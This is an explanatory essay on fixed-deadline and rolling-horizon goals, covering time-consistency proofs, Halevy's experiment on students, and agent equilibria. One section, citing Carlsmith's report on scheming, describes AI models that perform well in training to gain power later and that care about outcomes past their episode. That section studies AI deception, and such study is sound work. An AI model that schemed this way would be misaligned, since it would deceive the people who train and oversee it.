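# Fixed-deadline and rolling-horizon goals, and which of them stay consistent over time

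## Goals that end at a date and goals that cover the next N steps

A goal can be limited in time in two ways. A fixed-deadline goal covers everything up to some date and nothing after it. A rolling-horizon goal covers the next N steps, counted from each moment the agent makes a decision, so the period it covers keeps moving forward. Economists have written about this difference since the 1950s because it affects whether someone who makes the best plan today will still want to follow it next week. Computer scientists took it up when they had to decide how far into the future an artificial agent should count its rewards.

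Suppose an operator wants an automated agent to keep a server running. The operator could tell it to do so up to and including 31 December, or tell it every morning to do so for the next 30 days. On 1 December the two goals are nearly the same, since the first covers 31 days and the second covers 30. By 20 December, the first covers only 12 more days, while the second runs to 18 January.

Suppose the server also has a disk that will fail on 5 January and stop the server for a day unless the agent replaces it first. Replacing it takes the server down for an hour. The agent knows all this from the start. With the deadline, the failure never counts, so the agent leaves the disk alone. With the 30-day window, the failure doesn't count on 1 December, because the window closes on 30 December. It starts to count on 7 December, when the window first includes 5 January. From then on, the agent prefers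 an hour's outage to a day's, although it has learned nothing new since 1 December.

A goal that covers "the next 30 days" has a rolling horizon only if the agent restarts the 30-day count each time it makes a decision. If the agent counts the days only once, starting on 1 December, it has a fixed deadline of 30 December.

### Steps, weights and time-slices

A step is one unit of decision time. For the server it is a day; for a chess program it might be a move, and for a language model a single word-fragment of output. Write k for the step at which the agent decides and t for the step at which an outcome occurs. The weight w(k,t) is how much an agent deciding at step k counts an outcome at step t. If r(t) stands for how good the outcome at step t is, then the agent at step k ranks plans by the sum

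w(k,k)·r(k) + w(k,k+1)·r(k+1) + w(k,k+2)·r(k+2) + …

The sum starts at k because the agent can no longer change earlier steps. Multiplying every weight at a given k by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of plans, so only the ratios between the weights matter.

This set-up comes from *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011). In the older economic model, the weight depends only on the time between now and the outcome, t − k. Lattimore and Hutter let the whole list of weights change with the agent's age, so one notation covers both fixed dates and moving windows.

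The distinction goes back to Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). His example was the pleasure of drinking champagne next 26 September. He might give it a certain weight because the day is so many months away, or because it is his birthday. The weight will change (probably rise) as the day approaches if it depends on distance in time, but not if it depends only on the date. A fixed deadline weights outcomes by date, as with the birthday, and a rolling horizon weights them by distance.

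A time-slice is the agent as it is at one step, treated as a decision-maker with its own weights. Strotz wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals", and Lattimore and Hutter analyse an agent with shifting weights as a game with one player per step, each choosing only the action for that step. Treating the server agent as thirty agents lets us ask whether the agent of 1 December and the agent of 7 December would rank the same plans in the same order. If they would in every situation they might face, the weights are time-consistent, so a plan that is best now is still best when the agent later reconsiders it, as long as no new information has come in. The slices of the 30-day agent disagreed about the disk, so its weights are not time-consistent.

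### Five forms of weight

A fixed-deadline goal with deadline D has w(k,t) = 1 for t up to and including D, and 0 afterwards. The weight does not depend on the deciding step k.

A rolling-horizon goal of length N has w(k,t) = 1 for t from k to k+N−1 and 0 afterwards, so both ends of the window depend on k.

A reset deadline is replaced by a new one once the agent reaches it, as with "until the end of the current month". Outcomes have weight 1 up to the next deadline, which may be the present step, and weight 0 after it. Throughout December, an agent told to keep the server up until the end of the current month weights outcomes exactly as an agent with a fixed deadline of 31 December does. On 1 January, the first agent begins giving weight 1 to outcomes in January, while the fixed-deadline agent still gives them weight 0.

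Geometric discounting sets w(k,t) = γ^(t−k), where γ is between 0 and 1, so each further step of delay shrinks the weight by the same proportion. Lattimore and Hutter write γ^t instead. For each k, the two versions differ by a constant factor, so they rank plans the same way.

An unbounded goal has no step after which outcomes stop counting. In its simplest form, w(k,t) = 1 for every t from k onwards. Geometric discounting is unbounded too, since its weights shrink without reaching zero, but it behaves differently enough to need its own row.

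The table lists the weights on steps 1 to 6, in order, for an agent deciding at step 1, 2 or 3. A dash marks a step already past. The deadline is D = 5, the horizon is N = 3, and the reset deadline falls at step 5 and then step 10.

| Goal | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | –, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | –, –, 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Rolling horizon | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | –, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | –, –, 1, 1, 1, 0 |
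| Reset deadline | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | –, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | –, –, 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Geometric | 1, γ, γ², γ³, γ⁴, γ⁵ | –, 1, γ, γ², γ³, γ⁴ | –, –, 1, γ, γ², γ³ |
| Unbounded | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | –, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | –, –, 1, 1, 1, 1 |

At k = 3 the fixed deadline and the rolling horizon have identical weights, so someone who could inspect the agent's concerns only at that step could not tell which goal it had. The two goals differ in how the weight on a single outcome changes across the columns. Step 4 has weight 1 throughout under the fixed deadline, but under the rolling horizon its weight goes from 0 at k = 1 to 1 at k = 2. Under geometric discounting its weight also changes, from γ³ to γ² to γ, but its ratio to the weight on step 5 stays the same.

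By step 6, the fixed-deadline agent gives weight 0 to every present and future step. Lattimore and Hutter exclude this case by definition, since they require a positive weight on at least one of those steps. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015), which also uses a fixed lifetime, says only that the agent has presumably retired by then. If the agent is still running, its goal ranks all actions equally, so something else must determine what it does.

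Geometric discounting is much like a rolling horizon, except that the weight on later outcomes shrinks gradually instead of dropping to zero after N steps. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, measures how far ahead such an agent looks by its effective horizon, the number of steps after which half of the total remaining weight is left. For γ = 0.95 that is about 14 steps, however old the agent is. An outcome 100 steps away still has a weight of about 0.006, so it outweighs one today if it is more than about 170 times as large, whereas an outcome beyond a rolling horizon has no weight, whatever its size. Lattimore and Hutter mention a natural interpretation of geometric discounting, in which the agent has a constant chance of dying at each step and does not care what happens after its death.

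Goals with no time limit also have problems. Their reward sums can be infinite, and infinite sums can't be used to rank one course of action above another. Lattimore and Hutter therefore allow such goals only in environments where the rewards still to come approach zero in expectation. Hutter gives an example of another problem. An agent may claim a reward once, at a step of its choosing, and claiming at step k gives a reward of (k−1)/k. If the agent has m steps to live and counts them all equally, it claims at step m. If there is no last step, waiting one more step always gives a slightly larger reward, so the agent never claims and gets nothing.

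### Names in the literature

The sources use other names for these goals, and some of their definitions differ by one step. Lattimore and Hutter call the fixed deadline a "fixed lifetime" and define it by the condition t < m, so the last step that counts is D = m − 1. (Later in the paper they repeat the example with "less than or equal to", which lets the boundary step count.) Their "constant horizon" has the condition t − k < H, so H = N. Hutter includes step m in the lifetime, so there D = m, as in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*. Hutter's "moving horizon" of length h is a rolling horizon with N = h.

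More recent work often avoids the question by leaving k out from the start. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) assigns one weight to each date, requires the weights to have a finite sum, and calls the result a time-consistent discount sequence. It gives geometric discounting as an example.

A fixed lifetime is simple, but *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a longer treatment of Hutter's theory of ideal agents, gives a practical reason to use the other forms. The lifetime is usually unknown in advance, because how long people are willing to run an agent depends on how good its output turns out to be.

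### A date to finish by and a date after which nothing counts

"Move the server to new hardware by 31 December" also contains a date, but this date is part of what the agent should achieve and doesn't limit the weights. An agent with this goal may well care whether the new hardware works in March, and it may regard a move completed on 2 January as much better than no move at all. A goal is time-limited in the sense that matters for fixed deadlines and rolling horizons only if it has a cut-off of concern, a step after which outcomes have weight 0.

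AI models' tasks nearly always come with time limits, which are easy to confuse with limits on how far ahead the models' goals extend. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023), a report on whether models might fake good behaviour during training, discusses a model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem. The model may still care whether anyone solves the problem after the five minutes are up. Carlsmith imagines that it spends the time writing an impassioned letter urging the world to solve the problem some time in the next century, because it calculates that this makes an eventual solution more likely, whereas a model that cared only about those five minutes would have no reason to write the letter.

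A goal can also have a cut-off without mentioning a date. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that wants its reply to a user to be honest and is indifferent to everything the reply causes. In practice, its concern ends when the reply does. The weights describe where concern stops, however the goal is worded.

### Adding up the window or looking only at its end

The definitions above add up outcomes over the window. Every day of uptime before the deadline counts once, so a three-day outage lowers the total by three days whether it comes early or late. (Hutter considers this indifference to timing a drawback of plain sums, though an acceptable one when the lifetime is finite.) But the operator might have used "until 31 December" to mean that the server should be up at midnight on that day. Then the weight is 1 at step D and 0 at every other step, and the agent would take the server down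 for three weeks if that made it slightly more likely to be up at the end.

Rolling horizons also have an end-state version, with weight 1 at step k+N−1 and 0 elsewhere. An agent with this goal wants the server to be up on the last day of the current window, and if N is more than 1, it never puts any weight on the current day. This is an odd goal for a server, but a manager could reasonably be asked to always leave things in good order a month from now.

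How sharply a goal about a single moment differs from one summed over a period depends on what the state includes. For example, "At midnight on 31 December the log shows 31 days of uptime" is a condition on a single moment, but it rewards the same behaviour as a sum of uptime over the month. Goals here are summed unless stated otherwise.

### Why it matters which limits would last

Carlsmith says a model is "scheming" when it performs well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. On his account, a schemer must, among other things, care about what happens after the episode ends. An episode is the period whose results determine how training rewards or penalises the model's actions. It may differ from what developers call an episode, such as one game of chess or one conversation with a user, and finding its true length can require a close look at the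 training algorithm. A model that cares about nothing past the episode has no reason to behave well now for the sake of later gains. A time limit on a model's goals would therefore remove one of the conditions for scheming, if the goals really stop at the episode's end and the limit stays in place as the model becomes more capable and thinks harder about what it wants. When a model is near the end of an episode, a goal that covers the next N steps may well extend past it.

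A limit might not stay in place because of coherence pressure, which is anything that tends to replace an agent's conflicting preferences with ones that do not conflict. This pressure could come from traders who profit from the conflicts or from the agent's own attempts to make its goals consistent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) sets out the general argument that an agent is liable to lose things it values if its preferences break the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard formal account of rational choice. This does not imply that advanced AI systems must be coherent, and AI Impacts claims only that there will be some pressure towards coherence, without saying how strong it will be.

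Lattimore and Hutter prove that a fixed deadline is time-consistent and a rolling horizon is not. So if the pressure acts on conflicts between what an agent wants at different times, it would affect a rolling-horizon goal but not a fixed-deadline one. This leaves open what the rolling-horizon goal would turn into, because either a fixed deadline or no time limit at all would end the conflict.

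## Why a fixed deadline is time-consistent and a rolling horizon is not

Strotz gave the first proof about which weights let someone keep to a plan. He considered a consumer who has a fixed stock of goods to use up over a fixed period, and who weights the enjoyment of each date by how far away it is. The best plan spreads the stock so that one more unit would add the same weighted enjoyment at every date. When the consumer reconsiders the plan later, every remaining date is closer. Strotz showed that the old plan is certain to remain best only if the weights shrink by the same proportion for each further unit of delay, as they do under geometric discounting.

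He explained the result with the years 1956 to 1958. Someone who decides in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958 needs to know only how much 1958 counts relative to 1957. If that ratio is the same in 1957, the person will choose the same division. Under geometric discounting with γ = 0.9, 1958 counts nine-tenths as much as 1957, whether the person decides in 1956 or 1957.

### A test for any set of weights

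A fixed deadline weights outcomes by date, so a result about weights that depend on distance doesn't settle whether it is consistent. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, a later version of their 2011 paper, prove a test that covers both kinds of weight. It is their Theorem 13. Weights are time-consistent exactly when, for every step k, there is a positive number α_k such that

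w(k,t) = α_k · w(1,t) for every t ≥ k

So at each k, the weights on the remaining steps must be the agent's original weights for those steps, all multiplied by the same number. That number can be different for each k.

One half of the proof is short, since multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the ranking of plans unchanged.

The other half shows that any other change in the weights leads to a conflict in some situation. Offer the agent a choice between r units of reward at step t₁ and 1 unit at a later step t₂. The agent at step k prefers the sooner reward if r·w(k,t₁) is more than w(k,t₂), which means that r must be more than w(k,t₂)/w(k,t₁). Call this ratio the break-even size. If the agent at step 1 and the agent at step k have different break-even sizes, choose an r between the two. One of them then prefers the sooner reward and the other prefers the later one.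 To rule this out for every pair of steps, all the ratios between weights must be the same at step k as at step 1, and this is possible only if one list of weights is a multiple of the other. (The last line of the printed proof swaps the two plans, but this doesn't affect the argument.)

Weights of zero must be handled separately because the ratio may be undefined. Suppose step t has a positive weight at step 1 and weight 0 at step k. If the agent can have either 1 unit at step t or nothing, it prefers the unit at step 1 but is indifferent at step k. Lattimore and Hutter count this as a conflict too, because they define weights as time-consistent only if the agent has the same set of best plans at every step.

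Hyperbolic discounting, which economists often use to describe how people behave, illustrates the proof. In a simple version, w(k,t) = 1/(1 + t − k), so the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, counted from the present. Suppose the two rewards fall at steps 3 and 4. At step 1 their weights are 1/3 and 1/4, so the break-even size is 3/4. At step 3 the weights are 1 and 1/2, so the break-even size is 1/2. If r = 0.6, the sooner reward is worth 0.2 at step 1 and the later one 0.25, so the agent plans to wait. At step 3 they are worth 0.6 and 0.5, so the agent takes the sooner one.

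Strotz's result follows from the test. If weights depend only on distance, then the weight on step t+1 at step 2 equals the weight on step t at step 1. For the weights to pass the test, it must also equal α₂·w(1,t+1). Therefore w(1,t+1) = w(1,t)/α₂ for every t, so each weight is the same fraction of the one before.

### The five forms

A fixed deadline satisfies the theorem's condition with α_k = 1, because the weight on a given step never changes. This holds even after the deadline, when every remaining weight is 0, as it was from the start. The 2013 version of the theorem covers this case, which the 2011 version excluded.

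A rolling horizon stops being time-consistent as soon as the window moves. At step 1, the weights on steps N and N+1 are 1 and 0. At step 2, they are both 1. The weight on step N requires α₂ = 1, but no value of α₂ can scale the weight on step N+1 from 0 to 1.

When N = 1, the agent cares only about the present step, and time consistency also fails, but in a milder way. At step 1 the agent is indifferent to everything that happens at step 2, so its later choice at step 2 only breaks a tie and can't go against an earlier preference. A reversal requires a window of at least two steps.

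A deadline that resets is time-consistent between resets but not across them. If the deadlines fall at steps 5 and 10, the agent's weights at steps 1 to 5 agree with one another, and so do its weights at steps 6 to 10. But step 6 has weight 0 until step 5 is over and weight 1 immediately afterwards. The change in weights can therefore give the agent a reason to abandon its plan only when a period ends.

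Geometric discounting satisfies the condition with α_k = 1/γ^(k−1), which offsets how much the weights have shrunk since step 1. An unbounded goal with equal weights satisfies it with α_k = 1.

Strotz's result allows a fixed deadline to be time-consistent. People sometimes summarise the result as "only geometric discounting is time-consistent", which would rule out a fixed deadline, but *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency* (Drouhin, 2019) shows why this summary is wrong. Strotz's formula has a weight for distance in time, but it also lets the enjoyment of a given amount of consumption depend on the date, and this second part can include any weighting by date. His consumer also plans up to the same final date whenever the decision takes place, so even his standard example of consistency combines geometric discounting with a fixed deadline.

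Drouhin proves a continuous-time version of the test, and some of the weights that pass it are unusual, such as those of a consumer who always cares more about summer than about winter. Another agent that passes gives step t the weight k/t when deciding at step k. At step 1 its weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, the same as in the hyperbolic example above, so no question asked then could tell the two agents apart. By step 3, the hyperbolic agent gives step 4 half the weight of step 3, while this agent still gives it three-quarters, as it did at step 1, so only the hyperbolic agent changes its plan.

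### A reversal with a window of three steps

Suppose an agent with a rolling horizon of N = 3 can have 1 unit of reward at step 3 or 5 units at step 4, and it doesn't have to choose until step 3.

| Judged at | Steps that count | 1 unit at step 3 | 5 units at step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Step 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 5 |

At step 1 the agent plans to take the single unit. At step 2 it prefers the five units, although it already knew all about them at step 1. Judged by its weights at step 1, it has given up a reward of 1 for a reward of 0. An agent with a fixed deadline of step 3 would choose the single unit at both steps, and one with a deadline of step 4 would choose the five units at both steps.

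The step that enters the window causes the whole of this conflict. When the agent moves from step k to step k+1, step k drops out of its window and step k+N comes in. The steps in between keep weight 1. Any two plans that are still open at step k+1 must have had the same outcome at step k, because that step is over. So dropping it takes the same amount off both plans, and the difference between them can change only through what happens at step k+N:

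(lead of plan A at k+1) = (lead of plan A at k) + (A's outcome at k+N − B's outcome at k+N)

The agent changes its mind about the two plans only if they differ at a step that enters the window. In the example, they differ by 5 at such a step, so the single unit's lead goes from 1 to 1 − 5 = −4.

This also explains the direction of the switch. Suppose one reward comes sooner than another, and both start outside the window. The agent is indifferent at first. When the sooner reward enters the window, the agent prefers it, however small it is. Once the later reward enters, both have weight 1, and the agent prefers the larger one from then on. It can therefore switch from a sooner, smaller reward to a later, larger one, but not back, because the sooner reward is inside the window whenever the later one is.

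Hyperbolic discounting produces the opposite change. In the standard example, which Lattimore and Hutter also use, many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later they would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow. As the two dates approach, the sooner reward gains weight relative to the later one, whereas under a rolling horizon the later one gains. In a footnote, Strotz mentions a case where the later reward also gains, because the weights rise with distance at first. He says this would produce a kind of miserliness, in which someone saves for a planned expense but always puts it off. The weights in a rolling horizon never rise with distance, but the agent can postpone in the same way when larger rewards keep entering the window.

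The three-step window also changes more preferences than hyperbolic discounting does. In the hyperbolic example, the agent's preference between rewards at steps 3 and 4 changed only if the sooner reward was between 1/2 and 3/4 the size of the later one. With the three-step window, the break-even size goes from 0 at step 1 to 1 at step 2, so the preference changes for every pair in which the later reward is larger, no matter how much larger.

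The test shows only whether a goal is time-consistent, but Lattimore and Hutter also prove a limit on how much reward, measured by the weights at step 1, an agent can lose by always following the plan that currently looks best. The loss is at most the sum of the changes in the weights from each step to the next, up to the last step that counts at step 1. Small changes in the weights, such as rounding errors, therefore do little harm. With a rolling horizon, the weights change by 1 each time a step enters the window, which adds up to N over the N steps in the first window. Since each reward in their model is at most 1, the first window can be worth at most N, so the limit doesn't rule out losing all of it.

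### What each kind of limit gives up

Time consistency is easy to confuse with two other properties. Halevy's *Time Consistency* (2015) distinguishes the three by how someone ranks two payments with different dates.

Stationarity is a property of preferences at a single moment. The ranking of two payments depends only on their sizes and the gap between their dates, so delaying both by the same amount doesn't change it.

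Under time invariance, a payment's timing matters only in terms of its delay from the moment of decision. Someone who prefers $100 now to $105 in a week will therefore, when asked next month, still prefer $100 then to $105 a week later.

Time consistency also concerns choices made at different times, but the payment dates stay fixed. A time-consistent person who prefers $105 on 8 March to $100 on 1 March has that preference whether they decide in January or February.

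Halevy proves that any two of these properties imply the third. For example, suppose someone's preferences are invariant and consistent, and today they prefer X in n days to Y in m days. By invariance, they will have the same preference k days from now. By consistency, they must also prefer that later X to that later Y today, when X is n+k days away and Y is m+k days away. Adding k days to both delays therefore doesn't change their preference, which is stationarity.

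A goal with a cut-off can't be stationary. The agent prefers one unit of reward at the last step that counts to any reward one step later. If both rewards are delayed by one step, neither counts, and the agent is indifferent between them. Since invariance and consistency together imply stationarity, a goal with a cut-off must lack invariance, consistency or both.

| Goal | Stationary | Time-invariant | Time-consistent |
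|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline | no | no | yes |
| Rolling horizon | no | yes | no |
| Reset deadline | no | no | no |
| Geometric | yes | yes | yes |
| Unbounded, equal weights | yes | yes | yes |

A fixed deadline is consistent but not invariant. With a deadline of step 5, a reward four steps away counts at step 1 but not at step 2. A rolling horizon is invariant but not consistent. With N = 3, a reward two steps away always counts and one three steps away never does. An agent that has a cut-off and is also consistent must therefore count fewer of the next three steps as the deadline approaches. The theorems don't show whether it is irrational to give up consistency instead.

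In a blog post called *Time consistency and stationarity*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that Halevy's result assumes a payment's value is independent of what comes before and after it, an assumption Halevy says he doesn't make. Suppose you like a glass of wine now and then but not two days in a row. You had none yesterday, so you want one today. In ten days you won't want one, because you will have had one the day before. That breaks invariance, although your tastes haven't changed and you agree with your later self about both days. The objection matters for applying the three properties to people, but it doesn't affect the table, because the goals there add up the outcomes at separate steps.

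### Testing the three properties on students

An experiment run on a single day can test only whether preferences are stationary, so Halevy questioned the same people twice. His subjects were first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. They had to attend weekly tutorials anyway, so collecting a later payment took no extra effort.

Each student filled in lists of choices between $100 on one date and an amount from $99 to $110 a week later. The point where they switched to the later payment showed how much they wanted for waiting. In week 0, they chose between payment now and payment in week 1, and also between week 4 and week 5. In week 4, they chose again between week 4, which was now the present, and week 5. If a student's preferences are stationary, the first and second switching points are equal. Time invariance makes the first and third equal, and time consistency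 makes the second and third equal. The students also filled in similar lists for $10, and Halevy paid each of them according to choices they had made, though only a few received the larger amounts.

The main experiment had 117 usable subjects. Halevy also ran a second version with 59, in which the gap was five weeks and only the later choices determined the payment for the week 5 and week 6 dates. He wanted to check that the students in the main experiment weren't repeating their earlier answers just to reduce the risk from the random choice between the two lists. The results for the $100 lists were:

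| Pattern of choices | Main experiment | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| All three properties | 41 (35%) | 22 (37%) |
| Consistent only | 15 (13%) | 3 (5%) |
| Invariant only | 12 (10%) | 6 (10%) |
| Stationary only | 25 (21%) | 12 (20%) |
| None | 24 (21%) | 16 (27%) |

In the main experiment, 48 per cent of the students were time-consistent, as were 42 per cent in the second version. If differences of a dollar between switching points don't count, the figures rise to about 60 and 56 per cent.

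A test in week 0 alone would have given the wrong answer about consistency for about a third of the students in the main experiment. Of these, 25 made stationary choices but later changed their minds, and 15 made choices that were not stationary but kept to them. On average, the students were less patient in week 4 than in week 0. When choosing between now and next week, they switched at $103.68 in week 0 and at $104.92 in week 4. Most earlier studies had assumed that this kind of drift doesn't happen.

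Of the 61 students who made inconsistent choices in the main experiment, 37 became less willing to wait when the sooner payment was at hand, as hyperbolic discounting predicts, and 24 became more willing to wait, as a rolling horizon produces. The difference between the two counts isn't statistically significant.

A fixed deadline produces the "consistent only" pattern and a rolling horizon produces the "invariant only" pattern, but many other weights produce them too, and the experiment doesn't show that any student had a goal with a cut-off. Halevy suggests that some students in the "consistent only" group were allowing for the risk that a future payment might never arrive. A student might distrust the experimenter at first but be willing to wait another week once the money had arrived in week 4. Another might expect to miss more tutorials towards the end of term. If these expectations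 prove right, neither student has a reason to change the original choice.

### When the deadline is unknown

The same reasoning applies to an agent that has a fixed deadline but doesn't know when it is. For example, the server's operator might plan to keep it running until a date that depends on next year's budget. Let S(t) be the probability, judged at step 1, that step t comes no later than the deadline. A reward at step t counts only in that case, so its expected weight is S(t).

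By step k, the agent has learned that the deadline didn't fall before k. The probability that step t still counts is now S(t)/S(k), so

w(k,t) = S(t)/S(k) = (1/S(k)) · w(1,t)

This passes the test with α_k = 1/S(k). Learning that the deadline hasn't passed raises the weight on every remaining step by the same factor, so the ratios between the weights stay the same.

Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any of steps 1 to 5. At step 1, the weights on those steps are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. If the agent reaches step 3 and the deadline hasn't passed, the weights on steps 3, 4 and 5 are 1, 2/3 and 1/3. Step 4 counts twice as much as step 5 in both cases, so the agent has no reason to change a plan that involves those two steps.

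The hazard is the chance that a step is the last one that counts, given that it counts. In this example it rises from 1/5 at step 1 to 1 at step 5. If the hazard is a constant h, S(t) is (1 − h)^(t−1) and the weight w(k,t) is (1 − h)^(t−k), which is geometric discounting with γ = 1 − h. For example, a constant hazard of 5 per cent gives γ = 0.95.

Economists have used the same idea to model people who don't know how long they will live. In Drouhin's account of this work, such a person discounts the future at a rate equal to their ordinary impatience plus their risk of dying at each age. A constant risk makes the mathematics easy but is unrealistic, because it implies that the old can expect to live as many more years as the young. The person can still be consistent when the risk changes with age, as long as they treat probabilities in the standard way. Drouhin shows that if they distort the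 probabilities, for example by exaggerating small chances of an early death, they are consistent only when the distortion is a power function.

Uncertainty about a single deadline can't produce a rolling horizon. At step 1, a rolling-horizon agent is certain that step N+1 won't count, and at step 2 it is certain that it will. Learning that the deadline hasn't passed yet can't raise a probability from 0 to 1. A less extreme agent, which at every step thinks the deadline is equally likely to fall at any of the next five steps, including the current one, makes the same kind of mistake. Its probability that the deadline falls at step 6 rises from 0 at step 1 to 0.2 at step 2. By Strotz's result, an agent that reuses the same probabilities for the time remaining at every step is consistent only if the hazard is constant, because only then would updating give those same probabilities.

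An agent can respond to real news about its deadline and still be time-consistent. Suppose the deadline is step 5, but the agent thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the operator will announce at step 3 that it has moved to step 10. At step 1, the agent gives steps 6 to 10 a weight of 0.3. After step 3, it gives them a weight of 1 if the announcement comes and 0 if it doesn't. It may act differently in the two cases, but it could have planned for both at step 1, and it would have no reason to change that plan later. An agent with a reset deadline is not consistent in this way, because it gives steps 6 to 10 no weight until step 6, even if it knows from the start that a new deadline will replace the old one then.

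## How agents with a rolling horizon behave

An agent with a rolling horizon sometimes comes to prefer a new plan to the one it made earlier. Agents with exactly the same weights can respond differently, depending on whether they predicted the change and whether they act on it. A naive agent wrongly expects to keep to its plan, so at every step it starts on whatever plan looks best. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and plans around them. A resolute agent carries out its original plan even though it now prefers another.

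### A reward that grows while the agent waits

Hutter's example of a reward that the agent can claim only once also shows how a rolling horizon can go wrong. Lattimore and Hutter number the steps so that claiming the reward at step t gives t/(t+1). The reward is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2 and 3/4 at step 3, and it keeps growing without ever reaching 1.

With a rolling horizon of N = 2, the agent compares collecting now with collecting at the next step. At step 1, collecting now gives 1/2 and collecting at step 2 gives 2/3, so the agent waits. At step 2, step 3 has entered the window, and collecting then gives 3/4, so the agent waits again. Collecting at the next step always gives slightly more than collecting now, so a naive agent always plans to collect at the next step, never does, and gets nothing. Lattimore and Hutter describe this as an example of the worst behaviour that inconsistent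 weights can cause.

A longer window doesn't help. With N = 100, the naive agent plans at step 1 to collect at step 100, and at step 2 it postpones this to step 101. An agent with N = 1 does better because it collects 1/2 at once.

An unbounded agent that counts all steps equally also never collects, but only because it has no best plan, whereas the rolling-horizon agent has a best plan at every step and could carry it out.

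With a fixed deadline of D = 5, the agent waits until step 5 and collects 5/6, as it planned from the start. A geometric discounter with γ = 0.9 collects earlier, at step 3. Waiting from step 2 to step 3 raises the reward from 2/3 to 3/4, which is just enough to make up for the discount, but waiting until step 4 would raise it only to 4/5, which is not enough.

Chess programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead also plan with a moving window. Lattimore and Hutter say serious inconsistency seems rare in these programs, presumably because most games don't reward waiting in this way.

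### Predicting one's own later choices

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* calls time inconsistency an artefact of bad planning, because the agent anticipates its own actions incorrectly. This is true of the naive agent, but a sophisticated agent knows what it will do later and may still be unable to get the outcome it now most wants, because its goals at different times conflict.

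Lattimore and Hutter show this with an agent whose weights on steps 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 1 and 2 when it decides at step 1. At step 2, its weights on steps 2 and 3 are 3 and 1. The agent has these options:

| Rewards at steps 1, 2, 3 | Value at step 1 | Value at step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 8 | no longer available |
| 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

At step 1 the agent must either take the 4 units or take 1 unit and choose between the last two rows at step 2. A naive agent takes 1 unit because it expects to get the last row, worth 9. At step 2 it switches to the middle row, which was worth only 5 at step 1. A sophisticated agent foresees the switch and takes the 4 units.

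Backward induction starts with the last choice and works back to the first, so it can't be applied to the growing reward, which has no last step. Lattimore and Hutter therefore look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a rule that gives an action for every possible history. Under this rule, no time-slice could do better by its own weights if it alone chose a different action. The rule must also cover situations that never arise, because an agent that collects at step 2 may do so because of what it would have done at step 3.

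For the growing reward with N = 2, there are exactly two such rules. A time-slice waits if it expects the next one to collect, because the next reward is larger and still inside its window. It collects if it expects the next one to wait, because any later reward is outside its window. Collecting and waiting must alternate, so the agent either collects at odd steps and gets 1/2 at step 1, or collects at even steps and gets 2/3 at step 2. By the same reasoning, a window of N steps puts the collecting steps N apart, which gives N equilibria with rewards from 1/2 to N/(N+1).

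### Why an equilibrium exists but may not be unique

Lattimore and Hutter's Theorem 18 (Theorem 19 in their later version) guarantees at least one subgame-perfect equilibrium, whatever the agent's weights, if two conditions hold. The number of possible actions and observations must be finite, and the weighted value of the rewards still to come must approach zero in expectation. A rolling horizon always meets the second condition because its weights are zero beyond the window.

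The proof cuts the game off at some step T, so that all later rewards are zero. Backward induction then finds an equilibrium of the shortened game. Repeating this for larger and larger values of T produces an infinite list of equilibria. Since each step has only finitely many possible histories and actions, infinitely many of these equilibria must agree about step 1. Infinitely many of those also agree about step 2, and so on. The rule built from these shared choices is an equilibrium of the original game, because what happens after a distant cut-off makes almost no difference to any given time-slice.

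With the growing reward, this can lead to more than one answer. If the last chance to collect is at step 100, the agent would collect there, so it would wait at step 99 and collect at step 98. This pattern continues back to the start, so the agent waits at step 1 and collects at step 2. If the last chance is at step 101, it collects at step 1. As the cut-off moves further away, the answer keeps switching between 1/2 and 2/3.

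Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the agent at step 1 can choose between the two equilibria, since it moves first, and would do best to wait for 2/3. But the agent at step 2 can reason the same way, and it would rather wait and collect 3/4 at step 3. If every time-slice chooses the equilibrium it likes best, the agent waits forever, just as the naive agent does. The agent gets 2/3 only if, at step 2, it believes that it would wait at step 3, and the definition of an equilibrium doesn't provide that belief. Lattimore and Hutter leave open which equilibrium it is rational to choose, and regard the problem as another reason to use time-consistent weights.

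*Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (Ekeland and Lazrak, 2008) finds similar problems in a model where successive governments each decide how much of a country's output to save. The model has a continuous range of equilibria, which lead to different amounts of capital in the long run. Ekeland and Lazrak attribute this range to the governments' inability to coordinate their beliefs. If the governments discount the future at the same rate as the citizens, their preferences are consistent and the range shrinks to a single point.

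Ekeland and Lazrak identify the equilibrium with the most long-run capital as the one that successive governments could all agree to use. With the growing reward, there is no rule that the agent would agree to use at every step, because whenever a rule requires it to collect now, it would rather switch to the rule of collecting at the next step.

### Keeping to the first plan

A resolute agent with N = 2 plans at step 1 to collect 2/3 at step 2. At step 2, it would rather wait for 3/4, but it sticks to its plan. A sophisticated agent may also collect 2/3 at step 2, but only because it expects to get nothing within its window if it waits.

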